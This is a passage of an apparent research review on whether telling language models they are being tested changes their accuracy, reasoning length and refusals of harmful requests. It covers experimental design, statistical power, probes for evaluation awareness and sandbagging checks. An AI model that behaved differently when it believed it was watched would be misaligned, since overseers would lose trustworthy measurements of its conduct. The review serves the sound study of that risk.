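Both versions used the same problems, so comparing the results problem by problem gives a sharper test. Only problems that the model answered correctly in one version and incorrectly in the other help show which wording is better. Without a real effect, these should split about evenly between the two versions. A net gain of three would be the strongest evidence of an effect if exactly three problems changed, all in the same direction. Even then, chance alone would produce such a result a quarter of the time.

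The rubric experiment's gain of six answers at High could be stronger evidence. If exactly six problems changed, all in favour of exam wording, chance would produce a split that uneven about once in 32 tries. If seven changed in favour and one against, it would do so about once in 14. The published averages don't show how many problems changed in each direction, but the released scores for each run should.

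Ahmed and colleagues say they chose to "prioritize interpretable contrasts over omnibus significance testing". Their methods include intervals for individual rates and for differences in length, answer-only compliance and use of Arabic script, but the appendix lists no method for differences in accuracy. They recommend larger samples and tests at several temperatures.

The claim that the effects "are not noise" is harder to defend for accuracy. With the random seed fixed, a second run repeats the same random choices. Running the test with other seeds would show how much the results vary.

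### Failing to find a difference, and showing there isn't one

At Medium, the model got 15 of 24 right under both kinds of praise. A test this small would miss most effects worth knowing about, so the equal scores don't show that the wording had no effect on accuracy.

Equivalence testing checks whether any difference between two wordings is too small to matter, rather than whether a difference exists. The researcher first sets a margin, which is the largest difference that would be unimportant, say two points. The researcher then uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a true difference below −2 points and the other to rule out one above +2. If both are ruled out, the two wordings are equivalent within that margin. In practice, the researcher checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

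For the 15-against-15 result, the 90% interval runs from −23 to +23 points, so the experiment could show equivalence only if differences of up to 23 points are considered unimportant.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) used this method to compare prompts for the American law school admission test, with a margin of two points. It tested eight models under three conditions: a plain question, an expert persona with prescribed reasoning steps, and an instruction to reply with only the letter. This is close to comparing exam-like and everyday framing, and as in Ahmed and colleagues' comparison, the requested steps change along with the rest of the framing.

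A study that could settle the matter for GPT-OSS-20B would need many more problems. The standard calculation aims for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference d at the usual 5% significance level. With different problems for each wording, and accuracy p near 80%:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d² = 7.85 × 0.32 / 0.05² ≈ 1,000 per wording

Using the same problems under both wordings is much cheaper. What matters then is q, the share of problems whose outcome changes. If 10% change:

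n ≈ 7.85 × q / d² = 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.05² ≈ 300 problems

Ahmed and colleagues used between 24 and 50 problems per wording in their arithmetic tests. Showing that two wordings are equivalent within a given margin requires slightly more problems than detecting a difference of that size. Under the same assumptions, and with a true difference of zero, showing equivalence requires about 340 shared problems for a margin of five points and about 2,100 for a margin of two points.

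### How far ordinary rewording moves scores

The 10% figure may be too low. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded benchmark problems in ways meant to preserve the answer and counted how often a model's result changed. Across eight open models, including GPT-OSS-20B, 67.2% of problems changed outcome under at least one of roughly 13 rewordings. A single randomly chosen rewording changed the outcome for 30% of those problems, or about 20% of all problems. At that rate, detecting a five-point difference takes about 630 shared problems instead of 300.

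That study used temperature 0, which removes most random variation between runs, while Ahmed and colleagues used 1.0. If a model gets a problem right 80% of the time at that setting, two runs of an identical prompt would produce one right and one wrong answer 32% of the time. Averaging several runs per problem would reduce this variation.

Thakur and colleagues report large ranges between worst-case and best-case accuracy for GPT-OSS-20B. A problem counts toward the worst case only if the model answers the original and every rewording correctly, and toward the best case if it answers at least one of them correctly.

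| Benchmark | Worst case | Original wording | Best case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| MMLU (multiple choice, many subjects) | 23.4% | 81.2% | 97.0% |
| MATH-Hard (difficult mathematics) | 16.2% | 61.8% | 93.6% |

The 38% in the first row is a worst case across rewordings. No single wording gave that score, so the row doesn't show that a bad choice of wording lowers the model's accuracy from 95% to 38%. A model with an independent 95% chance of being right on each of 20 rewordings would get all 20 right only 36% of the time, so a model that is usually right can still have a very low worst case.

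Adding white space made the models miss 11.7% of the problems they had originally got right. Retelling the problem as a narrative made them miss 27.9%, and breaking it into a series of explicit questions made them miss 48.9%. These figures leave out the wrong answers that became right, so the net fall in accuracy is smaller.

Some of the damage may also come from faulty rewordings. One example concerns the total thickness of four books. As printed, with some text omitted, the reworded version asks for each thickness in turn but gives no measurements. The tested model replied that it had insufficient information, which was correct if the full version also lacked the measurements. Language models checked whether each rewording preserved the answer, and Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that no human did. Using other models for these jobs lowered the average share of problems lost to rewording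 from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%.

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) gives a more modest estimate. It tested two models with about 7 billion parameters on paraphrased science questions from ARC, a multiple-choice benchmark, and found that accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points. Most changes were from right to wrong, but some went the other way. Because these are average effects, they are the better comparison for Ahmed and colleagues' results. They are about as large as most of the accuracy differences between exam-like and everyday framing at High.

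Rewording a prompt doesn't always matter. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) had a model paraphrase 285 prompts about what to attend to first in a given situation, then discarded any paraphrase that either of two model judges rejected. On the remaining 262, the researchers found no reliable shift in four models' choices. They add that this doesn't rule out an effect from arbitrary rewording. The study measured which priority the models chose, so the result may not carry over to accuracy.

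In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on leading questions that named a candidate answer, such as whether a legal problem was "a courts question". They found that a model could have good average accuracy and still get some versions of a question wrong. These leading versions would make a poor baseline for measuring the effect of exam wording, because they push the model towards an answer and a neutral paraphrase should not.

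### A design that would separate the causes

Ahmed and colleagues recommend that benchmarks run each task under two framings "that differ only in evaluation scent". Their example is a rubric-like prompt against a casual, answer-only prompt, which also differ in the kind of reply they request. Separating the causes takes four versions of each problem:

| | Steps requested | Answer only |
| --- | --- | --- |
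| Test notice | A: "This is a test item. Calculate 347 × 86 and show your steps." | B: "This is a test item. Calculate 347 × 86 and give only the answer." |
| No test notice | C: "This is a new item. Calculate 347 × 86 and show your steps." | D: "This is a new item. Calculate 347 × 86 and give only the answer." |

The neutral opening in C and D keeps the prompts the same length. For any outcome, such as reasoning length or accuracy, the two average effects are:

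effect of the notice = ½ [ (A − C) + (B − D) ]

effect of requesting steps = ½ [ (A − B) + (C − D) ]

The main arithmetic experiment compared something like A with something like D. The difference, A − D, is the sum of the effects of the request for steps and the test cues, so the extra 363 characters at Medium could come entirely from either one or from any mixture. If the model were only obeying instructions, A would match C and B would match D.

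The two causes might also interact. For example, a test notice could lengthen reasoning only when the prompt asks for steps. The quantity (A − C) − (B − D) measures this interaction, but detecting it takes about four times as many responses as detecting an average effect of the same size.

Each version should also appear in several neutral paraphrases. A test notice changes the prompt's wording, so its effect means little unless it is larger than the effect of rewording unrelated to testing. In an experiment on safety prompts, Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, wrote each task in two paraphrases and placed each paraphrase in three frames: an internal safety evaluation, a live user interaction and a standalone request. The text around the task was otherwise identical and always came from the same speaker. The standalone frame matters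 because either the test frame or the live frame could cause a gap between them.

Burnat and Davidson list three reasons a model might respond differently to different frames: it may be sensitive to any change in wording, recognise familiar benchmark material, or respond to the test cue. Their full design compares the frame's effect with that of paraphrasing and checks whether the frame still matters for the least familiar items. They ran only a 20-task pilot and left both analyses to a later study. The planned study has 480 tasks, a number chosen to detect differences of ten points, but the pilot's estimates of the number needed range from 103 to 884, depending on the comparison. Their test frame also mentions safety, which could make a model more cautious even if the word "evaluation" had no effect.

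*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows that a crossed design can change a conclusion. Devbunova took the usual approach of training probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user prompts. She then had another model rewrite the user prompts in benchmark formats such as multiple choice. The probe classed 94.5% of the rewritten prompts as tests, but almost none when the rewriting changed only the tone, from conversational to academic. The probe had learned to detect a benchmark layout, so a similar result from other probes isn't enough to show that a model represents being tested.

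When Devbunova trained a probe on all four combinations of context and format, it classified only 7.2% of the rewritten prompts as tests and classified all the conversational test prompts correctly. This suggests that the model's activations contain some information beyond layout. But the conversational test prompts all came from one dialogue dataset, so the probe may have learned to recognise that dataset.

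Another option is to use prompts that people have already labelled. *The prompt is the tell not the reasoning trace* did this in a pre-registered experiment on six models, using 976 prompts from Apollo Research labelled as evaluation-style or deployment-style, with no added test notice. Such prompts are more natural than the four versions above, but the two styles also involve different tasks, so any difference in accuracy could come from the tasks.

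Testing GPT-OSS-20B on 630 problems, in four versions with three paraphrases each, would take 7,560 responses. That is about 12 times as many as Ahmed and colleagues collected, but they ran their whole study on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

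## Do models score higher, or only behave differently, when told they are being tested?

Jonnalagadda (2026), in *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, gave eight models prompts that announced a test without also asking for steps, which avoids the main problem with the GPT-OSS-20B experiments. Accuracy clearly changed in only one comparison, where a model gained 19 percentage points, possibly for reasons that have little to do with ability. Test notices can also change how often models refuse harmful requests, but the direction of the change differs between models, and its size differs between runs of the same model.

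### Accuracy with and without a test notice

Jonnalagadda's paper, a single-author draft from May 2026, covers eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and three open-weight reasoning models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking). Each model received 125 prompts from each of four public datasets. MMLU tests knowledge, and GSM8K tests school arithmetic. BeaverTails contains safety prompts, many of them harmful requests, and TruthfulQA contains questions designed to elicit common falsehoods.

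Every model answered each prompt once under each of four system prompts (instructions that come before the user's message), for a total of 16,000 responses.

| Condition | System prompt |
| --- | --- |
| None | Empty |
| Neutral | "You are a helpful assistant." |
| Test notice | "Note: this is an evaluation.", then a statement that safety researchers will review the response and compare it with behaviour in deployment |
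| Denial | "Note: this is a normal customer interaction in production.", then a statement that no testing is taking place |

None of these framings includes a request for steps, a longer answer or a particular format, so a difference in accuracy can't be due to the model following one.

The draft compares the test notice with the neutral prompt. Its 95% intervals come from a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the same prompts with replacement and recalculates the difference. Three of the datasets have correct answers, which gives 24 comparisons across the eight models. The interval excluded zero in only one of them, where Qwen3-235B's accuracy on MMLU was 0.190 higher with the notice (0.109 to 0.298). Among the five closed models, the largest estimate was a gain of 0.088 for GPT-4o mini on arithmetic (−0.024 to +0.208). Jonnalagadda also used a language model to look for sandbagging,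 or deliberate underperformance, and it found no evidence.

The other 23 results are weaker evidence than they look, because a test with 125 questions can miss differences that would matter on a benchmark. By the formula for shared problems, such a test can reliably detect a difference of about 8 points if the outcome changes on 10% of questions, and about 11 points if it changes on 20%. Only an equivalence test could rule out smaller effects.

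MMLU items look like exam questions with or without a notice, so the models may have responded in every condition as if they were being tested. Accuracy under the denial prompt would help check this, but the draft doesn't report it.

It also reports only differences in accuracy, not the accuracy levels themselves. A model that already answers 95% of GSM8K correctly can gain at most five points, and GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model than Qwen3-235B, scored 94.8% in Thakur and colleagues' test. Some of the arithmetic results may be close to zero because there was little room to improve.

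### Why did Qwen3-235B gain 19 points?

On 125 questions, a gain of 0.190 is about 24 extra correct answers. About one in 24 intervals would exclude zero by chance, and the draft does not correct for this. But the interval for Qwen3-235B is so far from zero that chance is an unlikely explanation, even though its endpoints are imprecise because they come from only 200 resamples.

Jonnalagadda suggests that the notice may have made the model try harder, or made the prompt look more like benchmark material from the model's training data, so that the model recalled answers it had already seen.

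More effort should produce longer reasoning and better results on other tasks. The draft doesn't analyse response length, and Qwen3-235B showed no clear gain on arithmetic or TruthfulQA. Arithmetic may have been too easy to show a gain. The TruthfulQA result is harder to reconcile with more effort, because the notice had its largest effect on how often the model mentioned being tested on that task.

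That figure comes from a separate run that recorded the models' reasoning. With the notice, Qwen3-235B mentioned a test in 84.0% of TruthfulQA responses, up from 13.6%. On MMLU, the rate rose from zero to 24.0%. If the improvement came from noticing a test, TruthfulQA scores should have risen more than MMLU scores.

This comparison also counts somewhat against the training-data explanation, since TruthfulQA is a public benchmark too. Jonnalagadda notes that if the model had seen the MMLU questions in training, accuracy should rise most on the questions where it also starts to mention a test. The draft doesn't report whether it does.

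A third possibility, which the draft doesn't discuss, is that the notice made answers easier to score. The answers were marked by a program, which can mark a correct answer wrong if it can't find the chosen option. If Qwen3-235B sometimes left its answer unfinished or in an unexpected form under the neutral prompt, and the notice made it state the option clearly, its score would rise without any improvement in its knowledge.

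Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so Qwen3-235B's gain of 19 points means it scored at most 81% under the neutral prompt. GPT-OSS-20B, which has less than a tenth of the parameters, scored 81.2% on MMLU in Thakur and colleagues' test. The two samples of questions may differ in difficulty, and a score on 125 questions has a margin of error of about 7 points. Still, a large reasoning model should do better than 81%, so something other than missing knowledge may have lowered its score.

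Refusals weren't the cause, because the difference in Qwen3-235B's refusal rate on MMLU was exactly zero. A few responses seem to be missing, because no whole number of answers out of 125 rounds to 0.190, and the refusal comparison for the three open models contains 1,474 pairs instead of 1,500.

Jonnalagadda released the individual responses, so anyone could count the answers the program couldn't read in each condition and compare response lengths. If the gain disappears when only the answers it could read in both conditions are compared, the gain came from formatting. If the gain remains and the reasoning is longer, extra effort is the better explanation.

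### A grading notice on a yes-or-no task

Nayan and colleagues tested a more exam-like notice, though on an unusual task. Each of their 400 questions asked a model to decide whether a piece of text came from a test or from real use, and the texts were split evenly between the two. In one version of the prompt, they asked the model to write out its full reasoning before the answer, in a fixed data format, and added: "Your chain-of-thought will be evaluated for faithfulness and coherence."

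The detailed results for this version cover 25 models. Accuracy fell in 12 and rose in 13, with changes ranging from a loss of 11.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to a gain of 16.0 points for the untuned 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The average change is almost exactly zero, so reporting only the average would make the notice appear to have no effect. Results from a single model would depend heavily on which model was tested.

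These gains and losses are weak evidence of ability, because many models only switched from one answer to the other. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, for example, went from calling nearly everything a test to calling nearly everything real use. Its accuracy rose by 98 points on the real-use items and fell by 75.5 points on the test items, for an overall gain of 11.2 points.

The paper's tables are also inconsistent for some models. One shows Gemma-3-12B-Instruct gaining 6.5 points with this notice, while another shows it losing 8.2. The notice also came with the request for reasoning and the required format, so the experiment can't separate its effect from theirs. Ahmed and colleagues' rubric test has the same problem.

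Nayan and colleagues also tried a prompt that came close to a threat. In the shorter version, they told the model that it was an AI undergoing testing. In the longer version, they added that training would modify an AI whose output didn't fully comply, and that this would affect its values and goals. Of the nine models with detailed results for both versions, eight were less accurate with the added warning, by between 1.5 and 15.5 points, and the ninth was slightly more accurate.

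With the warning, Gemma-3-12B-Instruct's accuracy rose by 65.5 points on test items and fell by 88.5 points on real-use items, compared with the original prompt. A model that has just read about testing and training may be more inclined to answer "test", so the warning didn't necessarily make the models reason worse. The same warning wouldn't favour any particular answer to a multiplication problem, so we can't infer much from these results about how threats affect arithmetic.

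### Harmful requests: a test notice and a "real" notice

Willingness to answer is separate from accuracy. A model may be able to answer a harmful request but decline, and telling it that it is being tested could change whether it declines without changing what it can do.

Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, with different wording added. A language model judged 19,775 responses, and a simpler program searched for typical refusal phrases. The table shows how often the models complied on average.

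| Added wording | Compliance, model judge | Compliance, keyword search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.0% | 17.9% |
| Academic framing | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| "A grader will assess your response" | 13.2% | 17.4% |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% | 17.3% |
| "Hypothetical situation" | 18.1% | 19.6% |

The grading notice lowered compliance by 4.8 points, and telling the models that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8 points. Lower compliance appears to be the better behaviour here, so these averages are little evidence that models behave better only when they expect a test. Both notices may simply make the request seem more serious. Extra wording alone doesn't explain the fall, because the academic framing had no effect on average.

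The result also depends on which judge scores the replies. The keyword search found a drop of only half a point under the grading notice. Across models and wordings, the model judge found 21 significant changes out of 140, compared with one for the keyword search. The model judge is probably more accurate, because a reply can avoid every listed refusal phrase and still give no real help.

The effect of wording also varied widely between models. The hypothetical wording raised compliance by 30.1 points in Qwen2-7B but by only 0.1 on average. The better models were at telling tests from real use, the less the wording of harmful requests affected them (a correlation of −0.79, or −0.77 after controlling for model size). This is the opposite of what we would expect if models changed their behaviour because they recognised tests.

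Burnat and Davidson compared both kinds of notice with a neutral request on 20 tasks. Each model gave 840 responses, which a language model judged without seeing the notice. The table shows changes in the refusal rate in percentage points. Burnat and Davidson report the first column directly only for OLMo-3, so for the other models it is the sum of the other two columns.

| Model | Test notice against neutral | Live-user notice against neutral | Test notice against live-user notice |
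| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | +11.8 | +7.5 | +4.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | −3.6 | +11.4 | −15.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −3.2 | +5.7 | −8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +5.0 | +24.6 | −19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.2 | +3.9 | −7.1 |

OLMo-3 was the only model to refuse more under the test notice than under the live-user notice, and that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.14). The live-user notice raised refusals in all five models. Nayan and colleagues also found that the "real" notice had the larger effect.

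Before instruction training, OLMo-3 refused 25.7% of the time under both the test notice and the neutral request, and 36.4% under the live-user notice. Its later training therefore seems to have made it more cautious specifically under the test notice. Burnat and Davidson suspect that the mix of refusal examples in that training caused the change, but they didn't examine the data.

OLMo-3's figures need careful reading because about half of its outputs on the harm-related tasks were empty, and the judge's instructions count an empty reply as a refusal. A notice that produced more blank replies would look the same as one that produced more considered refusals. A second judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, also found OLMo-3 least harmful under the test notice, but most of the differences between models disappeared. That judge flags any response that contains unsafe material, and it sometimes flagged refusals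 because they named the harmful topic.

### The same notice on Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-235B

In Jonnalagadda's main experiment, the test notice had no clear effect on refusals in any of the 32 combinations of model and dataset. The pooled change for the closed models was +0.2 points, with an interval from −1.8 to +2.3. That interval is misleadingly narrow because half the prompts were knowledge and arithmetic questions, which models almost never refuse. On the safety prompts alone, the changes ranged from −3.2 to +4.5 points, and a typical interval extended about 10 points either way.

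Later samples gave much larger effects for two models, in opposite directions. For the runs that recorded reasoning, the table combines groups of prompts that are separate in the draft.

| Prompts | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3-235B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety prompts, main experiment (125) | 0.0 | +4.0 |
| Safety prompts, reasoning recorded (75 for Opus, 125 for Qwen) | −34.7 | +12.8 |
| New safety prompts, reasoning recorded (192) | – | +20.8 |
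| Mixed test-style and everyday prompts (200) | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Alignment-test prompts (297) | −6.7 | +5.4 |

The first two results for Opus are hard to reconcile. Both runs used BeaverTails and the same notice, but one showed no change and the other a fall of about 35 points. The interval for the first, −10.4 to +12.8, is far from a 35-point fall. Jonnalagadda attributes the difference to averaging over four datasets in the main experiment, but the zero figure covers only safety prompts. The runs may have used different reasoning settings, which the draft doesn't compare.

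On the 297 alignment-test prompts, Opus refused about 20 fewer when told it was being tested, and Qwen3-235B refused about 16 more. Both confidence intervals exclude zero. These figures are a better guide than the largest effects, which open Jonnalagadda's summary, *The prompt is the tell not the reasoning trace*, because they come from the largest sample and a preregistered plan.

The other four models in that test each received only 100 prompts, too few to show that they were unaffected, as the draft says. DeepSeek-V3.2's refusal rate rose 5.0 points with the notice, almost the same increase as Qwen3-235B's, with an interval from −1.0 to +12.0. GPT-5.5's rate didn't change, but its interval extends six points in either direction.

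The mixed set contained 100 test-style and 100 everyday prompts from Apollo Research's labelled collection. Six models refused the test-style prompts more often than the everyday ones, by 7.5 to 13.0 percentage points, whether or not a notice was present. Five of these differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Under the neutral prompt, Opus refused 18 of the 53 alignment tests and none of the 47 capability tests. Alignment tests often concern safety, so topic alone could explain the whole difference, and these figures don't show that the models recognised a test.

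Opus also produced no reasoning on about half the test prompts, but almost always reasoned on the everyday ones. Ahmed and colleagues found the reverse with exam wording. Jonnalagadda suggests that the test prompts may have been shorter, so the model treated them as needing little reasoning.

### Which part of the notice mattered

One of the three claims in the test notice could work as an instruction. A model told that someone will compare its response with its behaviour in deployment might try to act as it would in deployment, which could mean refusing less. Jonnalagadda therefore tested each claim alone on the alignment prompts. "Mentions" is the share of responses whose reasoning referred to a test.

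| System prompt | Opus refusals | Opus mentions | Qwen refusals | Qwen mentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 29.0% | 3.0% | 25.6% | 1.7% |
| It is an evaluation | 27.3% | 2.7% | 25.9% | 22.9% |
| Safety researchers will review it | 25.9% | 3.0% | 28.6% | 17.5% |
| Someone will compare it with deployment | 25.9% | 4.0% | 27.3% | 5.1% |
| All three | 22.2% | 11.4% | 31.0% | 36.7% |

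No single claim had a clear effect on refusals. The plain statement that this was an evaluation, the most direct test notice in any of these experiments, had the smallest effect. It changed the refusal rate by less than two points in Opus and by 0.3 points in Qwen3-235B.

The effects of the three separate changes add up to roughly the effect of the full notice. For Opus, the sum is −7.7 points and the full effect is −6.7. For Qwen3-235B, the sum is +5.1 and the full effect is +5.4. This is consistent with each claim contributing a little, but doesn't establish it, because the intervals on the differences between the sums and the full effects extend about seven points in places, as much as the full effect itself.

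### Does mentioning the test change the answer?

Qwen3-235B mentioned a test 13 times as often when told that it was in an evaluation, with almost no change in refusals. Such a remark may only repeat the system prompt, so it isn't the same as verbalised evaluation awareness, which is unprompted. But it allows a test of whether the remark itself matters. If it does, refusals should change most on the prompts where the notice made the model start mentioning a test:

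effect linked to the remark = change in refusals where mentions began − change in refusals where they did not

In a first sample of 125 safety prompts, refusals rose by 23.8 percentage points when the model began to mention a test and by 1.6 points when it did not. The difference was 22.2 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 42.9, so the mention of a test seemed to account for the effect. Jonnalagadda then wrote down a plan for a repeat on new prompts, including a rule for when to treat the first result as a false positive. In the repeat, refusals rose by 20.0 points with the mention and 21.7 points without it, and Jonnalagadda accepts in the draft that the finding failed to replicate.

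The division into prompts with and without a mention of a test is unreliable. A language model searched the reasoning for mentions, and Jonnalagadda compared its labels with human labels on 166 responses. The strict rule used for these results excluded remarks about graders and about test or artificial scenarios, so it caught about 58% of the responses that people counted as mentioning a test, based on the draft's figures for each type of remark. The 166 responses weren't a random sample, so the rate in the experiment may differ, but some responses in the "no mention" group probably did mention a test.

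For Opus, that group also includes responses with no reasoning to search, and the rest showed only a summary of the reasoning. So the blog summary's claim that neither model mentioned the evaluation on these prompts is too strong.

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) intervened more directly by editing a model's reasoning partway through to insert or remove remarks about being tested. According to Jonnalagadda, they tested eight open-weight models on 500 prompts from each of four benchmarks, which covered safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions.

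Cohen's ω measures the difference between two distributions over the possible answers and is zero when they are identical. Inserting sentences changed the models' answers by an ω of at most 0.06, and removing them by at most 0.12. For a yes-or-no question that a model answers "yes" half the time, those values correspond to shifts of about three and six percentage points. When models mentioned a test on their own, their answers differed by at most 3.7 points from responses in which they didn't.

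Aranguri and Bloom (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire, reached a different conclusion. According to Jonnalagadda, they found that models behaved more safely when they mentioned testing unprompted, and they claim that these mentions made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on a benchmark called Fortress. Knecht and colleagues' small effects across eight models don't rule out a larger one in a particular model on a particular benchmark. Jonnalagadda's own Kimi results don't settle whether such mentions cause refusals either. They come from an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which mentioned testing in 2.6% of responses with the notice and 2.4% without it, so the notice barely changed the mentions that could have affected refusals.

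None of these experiments measured accuracy on problems with a fixed answer. Knecht and colleagues' benchmarks concern choices and opinions, while Aranguri and Bloom's result and Jonnalagadda's comparison of mentions both concern refusals. Researchers could apply the same method to arithmetic by inserting "this looks like an exam" into a model's reasoning on 347 × 86, letting it finish, and counting how often it still reaches 29,842.

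## When does longer reasoning produce more correct answers?

A language model chooses each token based on all the text before it, including what it has just written, so extra text can improve an answer only if it comes before that answer. For example, a model calculating 347 × 86 can first write 347 × 80 = 27,760 and 347 × 6 = 2,082, and then it only has to add those two numbers. If it starts with the wrong answer, 29,742, and then shows its working, the working improves the answer only if the model goes on to revise it.

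Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, write this as a sum over all the chains of thought a model might produce:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

Suppose a model gets 60% of multiplications right when it answers at once. When it reasons first, it writes correct partial products in 90% of attempts, and it adds those correctly 98% of the time. It gets the partial products wrong in the other 10% of attempts, and only 5% of those end in the right answer. Its overall accuracy is then 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.05, or about 89%. But if it got the partial products wrong in more than about 41% of attempts, reasoning first would make it less accurate than answering at once.

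A model may also reach its answer long before it stops reasoning. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) counted how often the correct answer appeared in each chain of thought on competition-style mathematics. On one problem set, both the count and the response length rose with problem difficulty. Text after the first correct answer can't have produced that answer, though it can confirm it or replace it with a wrong one.

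### Where step-by-step prompts helped

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that accuracy rose when a prompt led the model to write out its steps before answering. In arithmetic, the largest gain came from Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The paper suggests that writing out steps helps most under three conditions: the problem is hard and has several stages, the model is large, and increasing model size alone has brought little improvement.

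To check how widely this held, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 4,642 papers from three conferences in *To CoT or not to CoT?*. They found 110 that compared step-by-step prompts with direct answers, with 1,218 separate comparisons in total.

| Type of task | Average gain from steps (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Symbolic reasoning | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 |
| Logic | 6.9 |
| Everything else | 0.7 |

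The researchers then ran their own tests with 14 models and 20 datasets. Gains from longer reasoning reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, which has harder problems, but were close to zero on common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the response. The researchers checked that the direct-answer prompts made the models answer early, and adapted their marking program to each model so that few answers were unreadable.

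Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution from executing it. Writing out steps helped mainly with execution, and using an external solver for that part worked better still. Long multiplication is nearly all execution, so asking for steps should help, provided the model would otherwise have answered straight away.

### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

A model can write out reasoning before an answer without using it to reach that answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) examined whether the model bypassed a faulty step in a chain of thought, corrected it, or carried the error through to the answer.

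| Position of the faulty step | Bypassed | Corrected | Error carried through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 37.2% | 29.3% | 33.5% |
| Middle | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.4% |
| Late | 53.9% | 23.6% | 22.5% |

A third of early errors affected the answer, compared with fewer than a quarter of late ones. Part of the difference arises because a late error has fewer remaining steps to affect. The researchers consider task difficulty more important than position. Among late errors with three or four steps remaining, the model carried the error through in 38.1% of cases on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and 25.9% on MMLU, but only 4.8% on GSM8K.

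On school arithmetic, the answer rarely depends on any one written step. The text can still be useful, since a model that corrects an error in it is using what it wrote. But if a wrong step so rarely changes the answer, an additional correct step probably won't change it much either.

### Models that reason without being asked

According to Sprague and colleagues, systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already wrote out steps by default on reasoning problems by 2024. Many newer models do so before every reply, whatever the requested format. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, for example, the open-weight reasoning model Qwen3.5-27B generated a median of 2,445 tokens per question on BBH, even though the test format called for only the answer.

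Asking these models for steps should therefore help less, because they reason under both prompts, as GPT-OSS-20B did. The large gains of 2022 and 2024 came from comparing some reasoning with almost none, so they are a poor guide to how much exam wording could help here.

Switching a model's reasoning off allows the older comparison between answers with and without reasoning. Zeng and colleagues report that reasoning raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by 24.1% and used 4.5 times as many tokens. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of models on seven benchmarks. Reasoning raised accuracy the most per extra token on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The gain was much smaller on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, and longer reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

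Raising the effort of a model that already reasons brings far smaller gains. Wani and colleagues report the change in accuracy for seven such increases, and an efficiency score, which is this change divided by the growth in tokens. The last column shows the growth in tokens calculated from these two figures. It is approximate because the published figures are rounded.

| Model | Benchmark | Effort | Change in accuracy (points) | Tokens multiplied by about |
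| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | GPQA Diamond (science) | High to extra high | +0.3 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | HLE (expert questions) | High to extra high | +1.3 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU-Pro | Medium to extra high | +1.5 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | AIME 2025 | Medium to extra high | +2.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | Medium to extra high | −0.5 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA Diamond | High to maximum | −1.7 | 2.7 |
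| DeepSeek V4 Pro | HLE | High to maximum | +2.4 | 1.6 |

Wani and colleagues interpret the two losses as overthinking, in which further reasoning leads a model to abandon a good answer or stray from the instructions. The losses are too small to show that. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a fall of 1.7 points means about three fewer correct answers.

Other evidence also suggests that too much reasoning can lower accuracy. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites five studies from 2025 in which accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. This decline may not extend to simple arithmetic. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks as their reasoning grew longer. The researchers had to build new tasks to look for conditions where more reasoning reduces accuracy.

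### Why longer answers are more often wrong

Among finished responses, longer ones are usually less accurate. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), chains of thought under 256 tokens led to the right answer more than 80% of the time, and those over 1,024 tokens less than 30%. The rank correlations between length and accuracy were −0.36 and −0.44 for models trained with two different length limits. The paper takes this as a sign that long reasoning often reflects confusion. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) also found that wrong answers were longer in all four pairings of model and dataset tested, but is more cautious about the cause. Models might write more because a question is hard, or the extra text might introduce errors.

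Difficulty alone can produce a negative correlation, even if longer reasoning helps on every problem. Suppose a model attempts one easy and one hard problem 100 times each, and tends to write more on the hard one:

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
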